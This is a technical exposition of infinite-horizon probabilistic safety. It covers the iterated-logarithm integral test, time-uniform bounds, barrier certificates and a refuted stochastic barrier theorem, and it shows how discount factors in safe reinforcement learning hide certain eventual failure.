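The law of the iterated logarithm does not decide between envelopes that differ from the critical one by a percentage that shrinks to zero. A sharper result, the Kolmogorov–Petrovsky–Erdős–Feller integral test, covers these cases. Sasai, Miyabe and Takemura (2014), in *A game-theoretic proof of Erdős-Feller-Kolmogorov-Petrowsky law of the iterated logarithm*, write that Kolmogorov seems to have found it first and that Erdős published a complete proof. In their version, x(t) is the number of heads minus the number of tails in t tosses of a fair coin, and the envelope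 is √t·ψ(t), where ψ is positive, continuous and never decreases. The test uses the integral

∫ ψ(t)·e^(−ψ(t)²/2) dt/t,

taken from 1 to infinity. If it is finite, the walk almost surely crosses the envelope only finitely often. If it is infinite, the walk almost surely crosses infinitely often.

To apply the test, let ψ(t)² = 2·log log t + b·log log log t for large t. The exponential factor is then 1/(log t·(log log t)^(b/2)), and ψ(t) itself is close to √(2·log log t). Substituting v = log log t turns the integral, apart from a constant, into

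∫ v^(−(b−1)/2) dv,

which is finite only if b is above 3. Sasai and colleagues use b = 3 and b = 4 as examples from the two sides. With b = 3 the integrand is 1/v, so the integral is infinite and the crossings never stop. With b = 4 it is 1/v^1.5, so the integral is finite and they do stop.

At a million steps, these two envelopes are about 2,850 and 3,020, only 6% apart. For b = 3, the integral grows roughly as log log log t, so crossings become extremely rare, though they never stop. No one could tell from a record of realistic length which envelope a walk will eventually stop crossing.

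Balsubramani (2026), in *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm*, obtains the same threshold and finds that it also applies to a family of distributions with heavier, exponential tails. He writes the envelope as √(2t·h(t)), so his critical coefficient is 3/2, half of ours. Of that 3/2, 1 comes from the exponential factor in the integral and 1/2 comes from the factor ψ(t).

The continuous-time test of Debicki and Kosiński gives the matching threshold for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, √(2·log t + 3·log log t) standard deviations. Replacing t by log t gives the threshold for the random walk. If we check the controlled running example only at whole steps, crossings between checks no longer count, so the critical coefficient of log log t drops from 3 to 1. With that coefficient the hazards fall as 1/(t·log t), and with any larger coefficient their sum is finite.

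### From finitely many crossings to none

Safety requires no crossings, so having only finitely many is not enough. But if the crossings almost surely stop, a larger starting margin can make it likely that none occur.

Let M be the largest amount by which |x(t)| ever exceeds the envelope, or zero if it never does. If the walk crosses the envelope only finitely often, M is almost surely finite. If we add a constant margin m to the envelope at every step, the system survives forever exactly when M is at most m, and the probability of this tends to 1 as m grows. The argument fails for the envelope c√t, because m + c√t is smaller than (c + 1)√t once t exceeds m², and the walk is certain to cross (c + 1)√t infinitely often.

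The controlled running example shows how much the starting margin matters. Every envelope in the table follows √(2.5·log t), starting from the t at which it equals the limit in the first column. At 100 steps per second, all four envelopes are at about ±7.4 after a year.

| Starting limit | Probability of never crossing |
|---|---|
| ±3 | 74% |
| ±4 | 88% |
| ±5 | 96% |
| ±6 | 99% |

If the system kept running after each crossing, it would almost surely cross each of these limits only a finite number of times. The differences come almost entirely from the early steps, when the limits are narrowest.

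### A bound with explicit constants

Unlike the law of the iterated logarithm, a time-uniform bound gives the probability that a run stays inside an envelope at every step, starting from the first.

The simplest time-uniform bound is a straight line. If x(t) is a random walk with standard Gaussian noise, the quantity e^(λ·x(t) − λ²t/2) has an expected value of 1 at every step, for any positive λ. It is also a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies: the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Taking logarithms, we find that with probability at least 1 − α the walk stays below

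log(1/α)/λ + λt/2

at every step. With α = 1% and λ = 0.003, this line is about 3 standard deviations from zero at a million steps, close to the lowest that any such line can be there. At a trillion steps it is 1,500 standard deviations away.

In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues join many such lines into a curve. They divide time into periods that each last twice as long as the one before, choose a line for each period, and give period k a share of the total risk proportional to 1/k^1.4. This is a risk budget like those in the previous section, but divided among periods instead of steps. Balsubramani says the iterated logarithm results from spreading a finite budget over infinitely many timescales.

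For limits on both sides, the result is that with probability at least 1 − α,

|x(t)| < 1.7·√(t·(log log(2t) + 0.72·log(10.4/α)))

at every step from the first onwards. The noise must be independent with mean zero and, roughly speaking, have tails no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian. With α = 5%, the limit is 4,340 at a million steps and 4.56 million at a trillion. A limit that has to hold with 95% probability at the millionth step alone would be 1,960, so covering the entire infinite run makes it a little over twice as wide.

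Howard and colleagues also bound the chance of a crossing after any given step. This bound tends to zero slowly and is still about a quarter of α after a million steps.

An envelope that grows faster in the long run may be narrower for any run that an engineer cares about. For Gaussian noise, another bound in the same paper is

√((t + ρ)·log((t + ρ)/(α²ρ))),

where the user chooses ρ to make the envelope narrow around a particular time. This grows as √(t·log t). With α = 5% and ρ = 120,000, it is about 3,035 at a million steps, and it is narrower than the first bound from about 65,000 steps to 300 billion. Howard and colleagues advise against their closed-form iterated-logarithm bound in practice unless its simplicity is essential.

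### Which limits can widen?

A growing envelope helps only if the system can tolerate larger errors later. A road does not widen over the course of a drive, and the pressure at which a vessel bursts does not rise with age. If anything, corrosion lowers it. For limits like these, a proof that the state stays within a growing envelope forever does not show that the system is safe, because the envelope eventually exceeds the point of physical damage.

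Suppose the vehicle that adds up its measured movements makes an error of 1 millimetre per step, takes 100 steps per second, and has half a metre to spare on either side of its lane. The 95% envelope of Howard and colleagues reaches half a metre after 14,000 steps, or 2.3 minutes. The vehicle can correct its estimate by observing a landmark, but the error must still stay within a fixed limit between corrections. Even with an exact correction every two minutes, the error has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding half a metre before the next one. This chance is the same after every correction, so the vehicle is again certain to fail eventually, after about 4.6 months on average.

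The envelope can support a claim about the vehicle's stated uncertainty. If the vehicle reports its position with a radius that grows according to the time-uniform bound, there is at least a 95% probability that the true position along the road never falls outside that radius. Another system can use this guarantee to decide when the estimate has become too imprecise to drive by. An error budget that allows more total drift on a longer journey is the same kind of limit.

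Widening limits also suit statistical alarms, because analysts can choose the thresholds freely. Dividing the bound by t gives limits around the average of the first t observations. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a confidence sequence. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence puts "for all t" inside the probability statement, while a series of ordinary confidence intervals leaves it outside. Joint and stagewise chance constraints differ in the same way. The analyst with the website could therefore check the result after every visitor and stop at any time, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

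The guarantee depends on the errors having mean zero. Suppose each of the vehicle's measured movements also contains a constant bias of 0.01 millimetres, one hundredth of the random error. The accumulated bias grows in proportion to t, so it eventually overtakes any envelope that grows as √(t·log log t). It reaches the 95% envelope after about 185,000 steps, or half an hour. Even a bias this small, if unmodelled, eventually makes a claim about the vehicle's position false. In an alarm, the crossing is useful because it is evidence of a bias that the engineer would want to find.

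For a run of known length, a widening limit is also no safer than a constant limit at its final width. Over a year, the controlled running example has about a 4% chance of leaving an envelope that widens from ±5 to ±7.4, but only a 0.04% chance of leaving constant limits of ±7.4. A designer who proposes the widening envelope should therefore be able to explain why a state of 7 is dangerous on the first day but acceptable a year later.

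## Barrier certificates over an infinite horizon

The straight-line bound in the previous section came from a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises in expectation. Control engineers also use supermartingales to certify fixed safe sets. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that gives an upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe, without requiring engineers to calculate how the state's distribution evolves. Where exit is certain, any such bound over an infinite horizon must be at least 1, so it gives no information.

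### From a supermartingale to a risk bound

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x).

The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most B(start). This follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. To derive it, freeze B at the value it has when the run first becomes unsafe. The frozen quantity is still a supermartingale, so its expected value at step N is at most B(start). It is at least 1 on every run that has become unsafe by step N, and at least 0 on every other run. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of becoming unsafe by step N, which gives

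probability of becoming unsafe by step N ≤ B(start).

The right-hand side does not depend on N, so the bound also holds for the infinite run. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the same proof for a general non-negative supermartingale. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) points out that Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single step, so Ville's inequality is strictly stronger.

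Infinite-horizon certificates work well for some of the earlier systems. In x(t+1) = (0.5 + 0.5·w(t))·x(t), with limits at ±5, the expected value of x² halves at each step, so B = x²/25 is a certificate. Starting from x = 0.5, it bounds the risk at 1%, as before, but without a sum over steps. The function (|x|/5)^5.5 also meets the conditions and lowers the bound to about 3 in a million. For the insurer with upward drift, B = e^(−2μx/σ²) is exactly the probability of ruin.

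*Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) uses a finite-horizon method for the early part of a run and a certificate whose expected value shrinks exponentially for the late part. In its example with multiplicative noise, the risk after step 20 is below one in 100 million.

### Why the certificate is empty when exit is certain

If the system is certain to leave the safe set from a given start, Ville's inequality implies that B(start) ≥ 1 for every barrier certificate B. So if exit is certain from every start, no certificate can give a bound on the exit risk below 100%.

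If the chance of exit in one step is at least q > 0 from every safe state, we can prove without Ville's inequality that B is at least 1 at every safe state. Let m be the greatest lower bound of B on the safe set, and suppose m < 1. From any safe state, the next state is unsafe with probability at least q, in which case B is at least 1. Otherwise B is at least m. The expected next value of B is therefore at least q + (1 − q)m. Since B may not rise in expectation, B(x) is at least q + (1 − q)m at every safe x, and so is m. But m ≥ q + (1 − q)m implies m ≥ 1, which contradicts the assumption.

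The true probability of ever becoming unsafe, as a function of the starting state, meets the three conditions, and by Ville's inequality no certificate can be smaller. A better search therefore cannot find a bound below this probability. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) similarly treats finite-horizon certificates as one-sided bounds on the exact value that dynamic programming would compute.

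Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, write that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish, and credit the result to earlier work. Strictly, the constant function B = 1 always qualifies, but no certificate can fall below 1 anywhere if every exit from the set counts as a failure.

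Santoyo and colleagues stop the process when it leaves a bounded state space, and count a failure only if it enters an unsafe region inside that space. Suppose the state space runs from 0 to 10, the unsafe region starts at 9, and the state follows Brownian motion. Then B = x/9 is a valid certificate, and it shows that the probability of failure from x = 1 is at most 1/9, or about 11%, which is the probability of reaching 9 before 0. If leaving through 0 is also dangerous, failure is certain and the 11% figure is misleading.

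A related problem arises when the model assumes that the state never leaves its state space. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) acknowledges that its set-up implies this assumption, and that it may seem restrictive when the noise is unbounded and the state space is bounded. If a certificate gives an infinite-horizon bound below 1 on the probability of leaving a bounded set under persistent Gaussian noise, an engineer should therefore check which exits the model leaves out.

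### Letting the certificate rise

The usual fix is to limit the horizon. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025), for example, requires safety for only a finite number of steps when the disturbance has unbounded support. The third condition then weakens to let B rise by up to c in expectation at each step from every safe state. Such a process is called a c-martingale.

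To bound the risk over N steps, add an allowance for the rises still to come and consider B(x(t)) + c·(N − t). At each step the allowance shrinks by c, which cancels the permitted rise, so the sum is a non-negative supermartingale up to step N. It starts at B(start) + cN and is at least 1 whenever the state is unsafe. Ville's inequality gives

probability of becoming unsafe within N steps ≤ B(start) + cN.

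*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) and Mathiesen and colleagues both use this bound for discrete-time systems.

The choice of B heavily affects how long the bound stays informative. For example, suppose x(t+1) = w(t), with limits at ±5 and a start at x = 0. With B = x²/25, the expected next value of B is 0.04 from every state, so c is 0.04 and the bound reaches 100% after 25 steps, although the true risk over those steps is about 1.4 in 100,000.

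An exponential function does much better. For B = exp(0.48·(x² − 25)), the expected next value is 5·e^(−12), or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the coefficient 0.48 minimizes it. With this value as c, the bound lasts about 32,600 steps. Because B is always positive, the smallest valid c is slightly lower, which extends the bound to about 40,700 steps. But the system's true half-life, the time by which half of all runs have failed, is about 1.2 million steps.

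Most of the gap comes from the shape of B. About two-thirds of B's expected value comes from safe next states, where B is positive even though every safe state of this system is equally far from failure. Nearly all the rest comes from unsafe states, where B grows far above the required 1. The true chance of exit accounts for less than 2% of the total.

We could instead set B to 0 inside the limits and 1 outside. Then c equals the chance of exit at each step, 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and this gives the same bound as Boole's inequality. This works well only because every safe state has the same chance of exit. When that chance varies across the safe set, a good certificate has to vary with it. In the running example without control, the 0-or-1 function would need a c that covers the chance of exit from the edge, about 1 in 160, so the bound would reach 1 after only about 160 steps. With the smooth function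 exp(0.33·(x² − 25)), c is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ and the bound reaches 1 after about 4,400 steps, though the mean time to exit is 68,000 steps.

This explains why richer families of functions can help. Mathiesen and colleagues represent B by a neural network and compare it with low-degree polynomials, the standard choice. On a model of a vehicle, the polynomial method either gave a trivial lower bound of 0% on the safety probability or ran out of computing resources. A network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons gave a lower bound of 87%.

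### Bounds that decay exponentially

The rest of the gap comes from adding c at every step, which takes no account of the runs that have already failed. Santoyo and colleagues avoid this in continuous time by letting the permitted rise depend on the state. They require the expected rate of change of B to be at most −αB + β. If β is no larger than α, the risk up to time T is at most

1 − (1 − B(start))·e^(−βT).

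This bound is always below 100% if B(start) is below 1. If α is zero, the bound is linear, B(start) + βT. A third formula covers a positive α smaller than β, and like the linear bound, it eventually exceeds 100%.

A discrete-time version requires the expected next value of B to be at most B + c·(1 − B) from every safe state. The survival probability at step N is then at least (1 − B(start))·(1 − c)^N. All four functions in the table meet this condition for x(t+1) = w(t) with the value of c shown.

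| Function B | c | Linear bound reaches 100% risk | Exponential bound reaches 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/25 | 0.04 | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| exp(0.48·(x² − 25)) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,600 steps | 22,600 steps |
| exp(2·(x² − 25)), capped at 1 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 million steps | 895,000 steps |
| 0 inside the limits, 1 outside | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 million steps | 1.2 million steps |

The last entry is exact. In other systems, the best choice of B uses the function η from the theory of quasi-stationary distributions, which measures the lasting survival advantage of each starting state. Setting B to 1 − η/(largest value of η) on the safe set and 1 outside makes c equal to 1 − λ, and the bound then decays at the same rate as the true survival probability. However, calculating η is usually as hard as solving the original problem.

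Designers often describe safety by a margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is positive in safe states. Turning this margin into a non-negative B requires an upper limit on the margin. Cosner and colleagues (2024) remove this requirement by replacing Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which instead requires limits on the margin's variance and on how far it can fall below its expected value in one step. Suppose the margin starts at 5, cannot exceed 10, and does not fall on average. Suppose also that it never falls more than 1 below its expected value in a step and has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality limits the risk to 50% and Freedman's limits it to 0.3%. Over 10,000 steps, Freedman's bound rises to 88%. Freedman's bound also does not apply to a distance that Gaussian noise can reduce by any amount, because its one-step falls have no limit.

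Cosner and colleagues (2023) warn against replacing the expected margin in such conditions with the margin at the expected next state, which is easier to calculate. For the margin 25 − x² and standard Gaussian noise, the expected margin is lower by 1, the variance of the noise, so the replacement overestimates the controller's safety.

### Certificates of failure

A system may be much safer than its certificate shows, so a weak bound does not prove that the system is dangerous. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, reverse the inequalities to obtain upper limits on the probability of staying safe. They look for a function v that is at most 0 at safe states and at most 1 at unsafe ones. From every safe state, its expected next value must be at least αv + β. The survival probability at step N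 is then at most

1 − (α^N·v(start) + β·(1 + α + … + α^(N−1))),

provided that the expression in the outer brackets is at most 1 when we replace the start by any unsafe state.

Earlier conditions also required v to be bounded, which excludes every non-constant polynomial if the system can reach arbitrarily large states. Xue and colleagues test their version on a random walk that starts at −0.9, takes steps drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and is safe while it is at or below zero. The upper bound on the probability of staying safe for ten steps is 100% with a polynomial of degree 2 and 51.4% with one of degree 14, while simulation gives 47.9%. For a model of two interacting populations over 50 steps, the upper bound is 82.0% under the new condition and 94.5% under the older one, while simulation gives 81.4%.

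These conditions can also prove that failure is certain. For x(t+1) = w(t), let v be 0 inside the limits and 1 outside, with α = 1 − q and β = q. The conditions then hold for every N and give an upper bound of (1 − q)^N on the survival probability. This bound equals the exact probability and tends to zero as N grows.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives lower and upper bounds over an infinite horizon for neural-network-controlled systems. Xue and colleagues say it relies on strong invariance assumptions, which persistent unbounded noise would violate on any bounded set.

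### A false theorem in continuous time

In continuous time, a controller can react at every instant, and some papers claim that it can then keep a system safe with probability one despite Gaussian noise. Let d(x) be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, such as the distance to the boundary. Without noise, the controller can keep the system safe by ensuring that d never falls at a rate greater than its current value. Then d stays at or above d(start)·e^(−t) and never reaches zero. Engineers call such a function a zeroing barrier function.

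*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) extended this idea to systems with noise by placing the same limit on the expected rate of change of d, and concluded that the system stays safe forever with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that both the theorem and its proof are wrong, and listed five later papers that had used the result.

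Their counterexample is uncontrolled Brownian motion, where the safe states are those at or above zero and d(x) = x. The expected rate of change of d is zero, which is never below −d in the safe set, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts above a single limit is certain to cross it eventually, as shown earlier. The condition constrains only the average of d, so runs that move far into the safe set can offset runs that leave it.

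The error in the proof is in an induction over time intervals. The proof divided each run into periods when d was above some level and periods when it was below, and carried an inequality from each period to the next. But Brownian motion that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often in any interval after that, however short. So the start and end times the proof assigned to successive periods all coincide, and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

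Nishimura and Hoshino had already noticed in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022) that Clark's theorem conflicted with another published result. They gave an example in which the controller satisfies the condition but applies no net push at the boundary, so noise can carry the state across.

The zeroing condition does support a finite-time guarantee. If d has a maximum value D on the safe set, we can take B = 1 − d/D and α = β = 1 in the bound of Santoyo and colleagues. The system then stays in the safe set until time T with probability at least (d(start)/D)·e^(−T). Wang, Meng and colleagues derive a guarantee of this kind in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021), and note that the guaranteed probability becomes very small over long periods.

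### Why reciprocal barriers succeed

Clark's paper also contains a theorem about reciprocal barrier functions, which tend to infinity at the boundary, such as B = 1/d. The controller must keep the expected rate of change of B below a limit that depends on the state. So and colleagues found the same faulty induction in the proof but proved the theorem by another method.

For a bounded safe set, we can see why it is true from the linear bound. The limit on the expected rate of change is then at most some constant b. The probability that B reaches a level K by time T is therefore at most

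(B(start) + bT)/K.

For the state to reach the boundary, B would have to pass every level K. The bound tends to zero as K grows, so the probability of reaching the boundary by time T is zero. Since this holds for every T, the probability of ever reaching the boundary is also zero.

The condition is hard to satisfy because noise raises the expected value of 1/d. If d is 0.1, then 1/d is 10. If noise is equally likely to raise or lower d by 0.05, 1/d becomes 6.7 or 20, which average 13.3. Noise of strength σ acting directly on d raises the expected value of 1/d at rate σ²/d³, while a push away from the boundary at speed μ lowers it at rate μ/d². To offset the noise near the boundary, μ must therefore be about σ²/d, which grows without limit as d approaches 0.

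Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a state x that tends to grow at rate x, where the safe states are those below 1. Without noise, the control needed near the boundary approaches −1. With noise, the control must be at most

d³ − x − σ²/d, where d = 1 − x.

(Their formula mistakenly doubles the last term.) For σ = 1, this is about −101 at a distance of 0.01 and about −1,001 at a distance of 0.001.

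So and colleagues also show how fast the push must grow. When the noise has constant strength σ, a push of σ²/(2d) is enough to keep d from ever reaching zero. A push proportional to 1/√d also grows without limit as d shrinks, but it leaves a positive probability of reaching the boundary. Two-dimensional Brownian motion helps explain the threshold. A particle's distance r from a fixed point has an outward drift of 1/(2r), by a formula in Wang and colleagues, which matches σ²/(2d) when σ = 1, and the particle almost surely never hits that point.

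No real actuator can supply unlimited force. Suppose the state follows Brownian motion with σ = 1 between limits at ±5, and a controller pushes it towards the centre with strength 1/d, where d is the distance to the nearer limit. If the force is capped at 100, exit is certain again, after about 35,000 units of time on average. A constant push of 2 towards the centre would keep the state inside for about 60 million units on average. The capped reciprocal controller does worse because it pushes hard only when the state is very close to a limit.

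The need for unlimited force also removes much of the appeal of zeroing barriers. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) prefers them in systems without noise because, unlike a reciprocal barrier, a zeroing barrier is still defined if a model error carries the state across the boundary, and the control need not become infinite. Nishimura and Hoshino show how to modify a zeroing barrier so that it guarantees safety with probability one under noise, but the control then generally becomes infinite at the boundary, as it does with a reciprocal barrier.

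### Why a sampled controller cannot do the same

A digital controller measures the state and updates its input only at discrete times. Cosner and colleagues (2024) remark that the continuous-time guarantees generally need controllers with "functionally infinite bandwidth", meaning they can respond instantly. A continuous path must get arbitrarily close to the boundary before reaching it, and an ideal controller can push harder as the path approaches. In discrete time, the state can jump from the centre of the safe set to the outside in a single step, before the controller can respond.

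This difficulty remains even with unlimited force, because the controller can still choose only the mean of the next state. B is infinite at the boundary and beyond, and Gaussian noise takes the next state there with positive probability. The expected next value of B is therefore infinite whatever the controller does, so the reciprocal condition cannot be met.

Faster sampling can make failure extremely rare. Suppose a controller returns the Brownian motion between ±5 exactly to zero at each sample. With one sample per unit of time, the probability that the state is outside the limits at the next sample is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. With ten samples per unit, it falls below 1 in 10⁵⁵ but stays positive. Including excursions between samples roughly doubles both probabilities. The second probability depends on the Gaussian model holding almost 16 standard deviations from the mean.

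## Discount factors as a chance of stopping

Under persistent unbounded noise, a certificate for a bounded safe set is informative only over a limited number of steps. Reinforcement learning often has no fixed last step but gives later steps less weight, which also limits the horizon, though less visibly. A policy that is certain to fail eventually can therefore satisfy a safety limit that looks strict.

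### Rewards, costs and a random ending

In constrained reinforcement learning, the program receives a safety cost c(t) as well as a reward r(t) at each step. The cost might be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and step t has weight γ^t. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected value of

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

among those that keep the expected value of the same sum for costs at or below a limit.

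These weights are also probabilities. Suppose that after each step the episode ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the state, and that ending does no harm. Step t then takes place with probability γ^t, because the episode has to continue t times in a row. If we add up the unweighted rewards of the steps that take place, r(t) contributes γ^t·r(t) on average, so the expected total equals the discounted sum. The episode lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

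Now let the cost be 1 at the exit time and 0 at every other step. An episode costs 1 if the system fails before the random ending and 0 otherwise, so

expected discounted cost = expected value of γ^(exit time) = probability of failing before the episode ends.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove that a limit δ on the discounted cost of first failure is the same as a limit on the probability of failure averaged over all horizons, where a horizon of h steps has weight (1 − γ)·γ^h. (Their main text and their proof count the steps of a horizon differently, which changes the cost by a factor of γ.) *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) proves the matching result for survival, that its discounted safety value equals the probability that the system stays safe until a geometrically distributed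 random time.

### How a policy that is certain to fail can pass

Suppose the hazard is q at every step, so that failure is certain. Multiplying the probability of first failing at step t, q·(1 − q)^(t−1), by γ^t and adding over all steps gives

discounted failure cost = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

For small q and γ close to 1, this is roughly q/(q + 1 − γ), the chance that failure comes before the harmless ending. The numerator is the rate of failure, and the denominator is the combined rate of the two events.

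To keep the cost at or below δ, the hazard must satisfy

q ≤ δ(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − δ)).

The table shows the cost for a hazard of 1 in 10,000 and the largest hazard that meets a 1% limit. Times assume 100 steps per second.

| γ | Mean episode | Discounted failure cost at q = 10⁻⁴ | Largest hazard that passes a 1% limit | Mean time to failure at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 second | 0.0098 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 98 seconds |
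| 0.999 | 10 seconds | 0.091 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 minutes |
| 0.9999 | 100 seconds | 0.50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 hours |
| 0.99999 | 17 minutes | 0.91 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 27 hours |

At γ = 0.99, the policy with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 meets the 1% limit. Under this policy, the system stays in the safe set for 100 seconds on average, and its chance of staying there for an hour is about 2 in 10¹⁶. The calculation for the 1% limit is correct, but it covers an episode that lasts one second on average.

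As γ approaches 1, the discounted cost approaches the probability of ever failing. Under persistent unbounded noise that probability is 1, so every policy exceeds any cost limit below 1 once γ is close enough to 1. In the running example, where the safe set runs from −5 to 5, no controller can bring the hazard below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so no policy can meet a 1% limit on the discounted cost when γ is above about 0.99994.

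The discounted cost at a single γ also doesn't show when failures happen. At γ = 0.99, a policy with a 0.99% chance of failing at the first step and no risk afterwards has the same discounted cost as the policy above, 0.98%, but it survives an hour with probability 99%. A third policy might always fail at step 459, perhaps because it drains a battery. This policy also passes, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01, while a policy with a 2% chance of failing at the first step and no later risk would not pass.

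For a fixed number of steps N, we can still extract a guarantee. Any failure by step N contributes at least γ^N to the cost, so

probability of failing within N steps ≤ δ/γ^N.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, this limits the risk to 2.7% over 100 steps, but the bound exceeds 100% from step 459 onwards. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a probability constraint with a discounted one and establishes a "safe horizon" over which the resulting policy is safe. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the trade-off between this horizon, the safety level and γ, and calculates the limit on the discounted sum from the designer's chosen safety level and horizon.

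A discounted value also gives a lower bound on the mean time to failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a bound using a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for failure. If δ is the discounted failure cost, the mean time to failure is at least log δ/log γ. For the policy with constant hazard, the bound is 460 steps, while the true mean is 10,000. The bound is exact for a policy that always fails at the same step.

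### Accumulated cost

The random-ending probability above applies when only the first failure incurs a penalty. Papers on safe reinforcement learning also use γ in three other ways: to discount penalties that keep accumulating, inside functions that measure a safety margin, and as a chance of continuing that falls with each violation.

Many constraints add 1 for every unsafe step and let the system continue. The discounted sum is then the expected number of unsafe steps before the random ending. Multiplying this sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted share of time spent unsafe, which tends to the long-run share of unsafe steps as γ approaches 1.

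Accumulated cost is a sensible measure for a system that can recover from an exit, or for a budget such as fuel or total exposure. It doesn't show how likely the system is to survive, because an expected cost of 0.05 could come from a 5% chance of one early unsafe step or a much smaller chance of a long excursion. The accumulated cost is never below the first-failure cost, so limiting it also limits the first-failure cost, but may exclude policies that rarely fail but recover slowly. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats constraints on probability and on accumulated cost as separate problems and presents an algorithm designed for the probability constraint.

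### Discounting a safety margin

Reachability methods score a state by a margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and ask how bad the margin will become over an entire run. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes a discounted equation for this purpose, which it credits to Fisac and colleagues:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·max{ℓ(x), V(next state)}.

The margin ℓ is positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones. At each step, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ, and the result is the current margin. Otherwise, the episode continues, and the result is the worse of the current margin and the result from the next state onward.

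In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) extend this to tasks where the system must reach a target without passing through a failure region. An episode that ends before the system reaches the target now counts as a failure. The states that count as successful under their discounted equation are therefore always a subset of the truly successful ones, and under mild conditions this subset approaches the full set as γ approaches 1. Hsu and colleagues point out that the earlier safety-only equation lacks this guarantee.

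With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the safety-only test can be too lenient and the reach-avoid test too strict. Let the safety margin be −1 in safe states and +1 in unsafe ones. If the system will fail after k steps, the safety-only value at the start is 2·0.99^k − 1. This is negative for k of 69 or more, so a state from which failure is certain counts as safe. In the reach-avoid equation, let the target margin be +1 outside the target and −1 inside it. If the system will safely reach its target after k steps, the value at the start is 1 − 2·0.99^k. This is positive for k of 69 or more, so a state from which success is certain counts as unsuccessful.

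The strict version is better for safety, but its guarantee covers only exact solutions for deterministic systems, and it ends when the system reaches the target. When Hsu and colleagues approximated the solution with a neural network, the false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. For the cars, they reduced the rate to zero by simulating the learned policy from each state before trusting it, which requires an accurate simulator.

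They also compared their method with one that minimises a discounted sum of costs, using a particle that has to steer around obstacles. With two thin obstacles, the policies trained on the sum failed to avoid them in the central region. The reach-avoid policy gave the correct result everywhere except near part of the boundary. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the reach-avoid objective, which encodes the task itself and does not depend on a well-chosen penalty.

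### A chance of continuing that falls with each violation

In the methods so far, the discount factor γ is the same at every step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) lowers it whenever the system breaks a limit. Each state-action pair has a continuation probability α, which is 1 if there is no violation. In the paper's experiments, α is e^(−λc), where c measures the size of the violation and λ sets how strongly it counts. The method multiplies the reward by α and replaces γ with γα.

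With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.2 and a violation of size 1, α is 0.82 and the discount factor for that step drops to 0.81. All later rewards lose 18% of their value, as if the run had an 18% chance of ending there. The constraint sets a minimum probability that the run reaches its ordinary geometric ending without a violation ending it first. If α were zero at every violation, this would be the first-failure constraint again.

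Adding a constant to the reward strengthens the incentive to survive, because the policy receives the constant only while the run continues. Milosevic and colleagues use this to avoid searching separately for the right penalty. In their walking task, the reward is 1 minus the effort, so the 1 already rewards survival.

The method accounts for total violation only indirectly. Suppose 10% of runs have a total violation of 100 before the geometric ending and the rest have none. With λ = 0.2, practically none of the bad runs survive, so the survival probability is 90%. Raising the total violation in those runs to a million leaves the survival probability unchanged but raises the expected total violation from 10 to 100,000. The paper proves that a single survival probability cannot bound the expected total violation in general, though it can when the violations follow a particular exponential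 pattern.

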